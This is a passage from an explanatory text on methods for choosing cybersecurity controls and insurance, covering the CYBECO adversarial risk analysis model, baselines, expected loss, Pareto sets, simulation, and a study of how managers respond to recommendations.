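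Vassileiadis, Couce Vieira and colleagues (2019) use this last distinction in *CYBECO*. Their model for choosing controls and insurance treats accidents and untargeted attacks as chance events, but a targeted attack as the attacker's decision. The defender doesn't know what the attacker wants or believes, so the model draws many possible versions of the attacker at random and works out the best attack for each. It uses the share of versions that lead to an attack as the probability of that attack. This approach, called adversarial risk analysis, keeps the probabilities and responds to Cox's objection, but it takes more work. The researchers think the effort is worthwhile mainly where the stakes are very high, as in critical infrastructure.

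### Choosing a method

An organisation with few security staff and no incident records should start with a tailored baseline, especially if it has to satisfy an auditor or a regulator. More elaborate methods would give it precise answers based on guesses. If it has money left and a good idea of who might attack, it can then rank the attacker's objectives and apply the running-total check to the result.

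A bank or an insurer with years of loss data can do better by using expected loss to select controls. The result is in dollars, so a finance director can compare it with other uses of the money, including a larger security budget. If one system's failure would stop several others, the analyst should account for the dependencies between assets before trusting the total.

A Pareto set is more useful than a single recommendation when the budget is undecided or managers disagree about how much inconvenience to accept for better security. Simulation suits a large organisation that already keeps an accurate inventory of its systems and worries about multi-step attacks. Its specialists can study the attack paths while senior managers compare cost, detection and damage.

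The people who pay for security controls may not follow a recommendation, whichever method produced it. Vassileiadis and colleagues tested their tool's output on 2,000 employees of small and medium-sized firms, all in management or security jobs. Only 30% said they had bought the recommended strategy. The others understood the ranking but preferred a different price or kind of protection, so an analyst should also present the second- and third-best plans.
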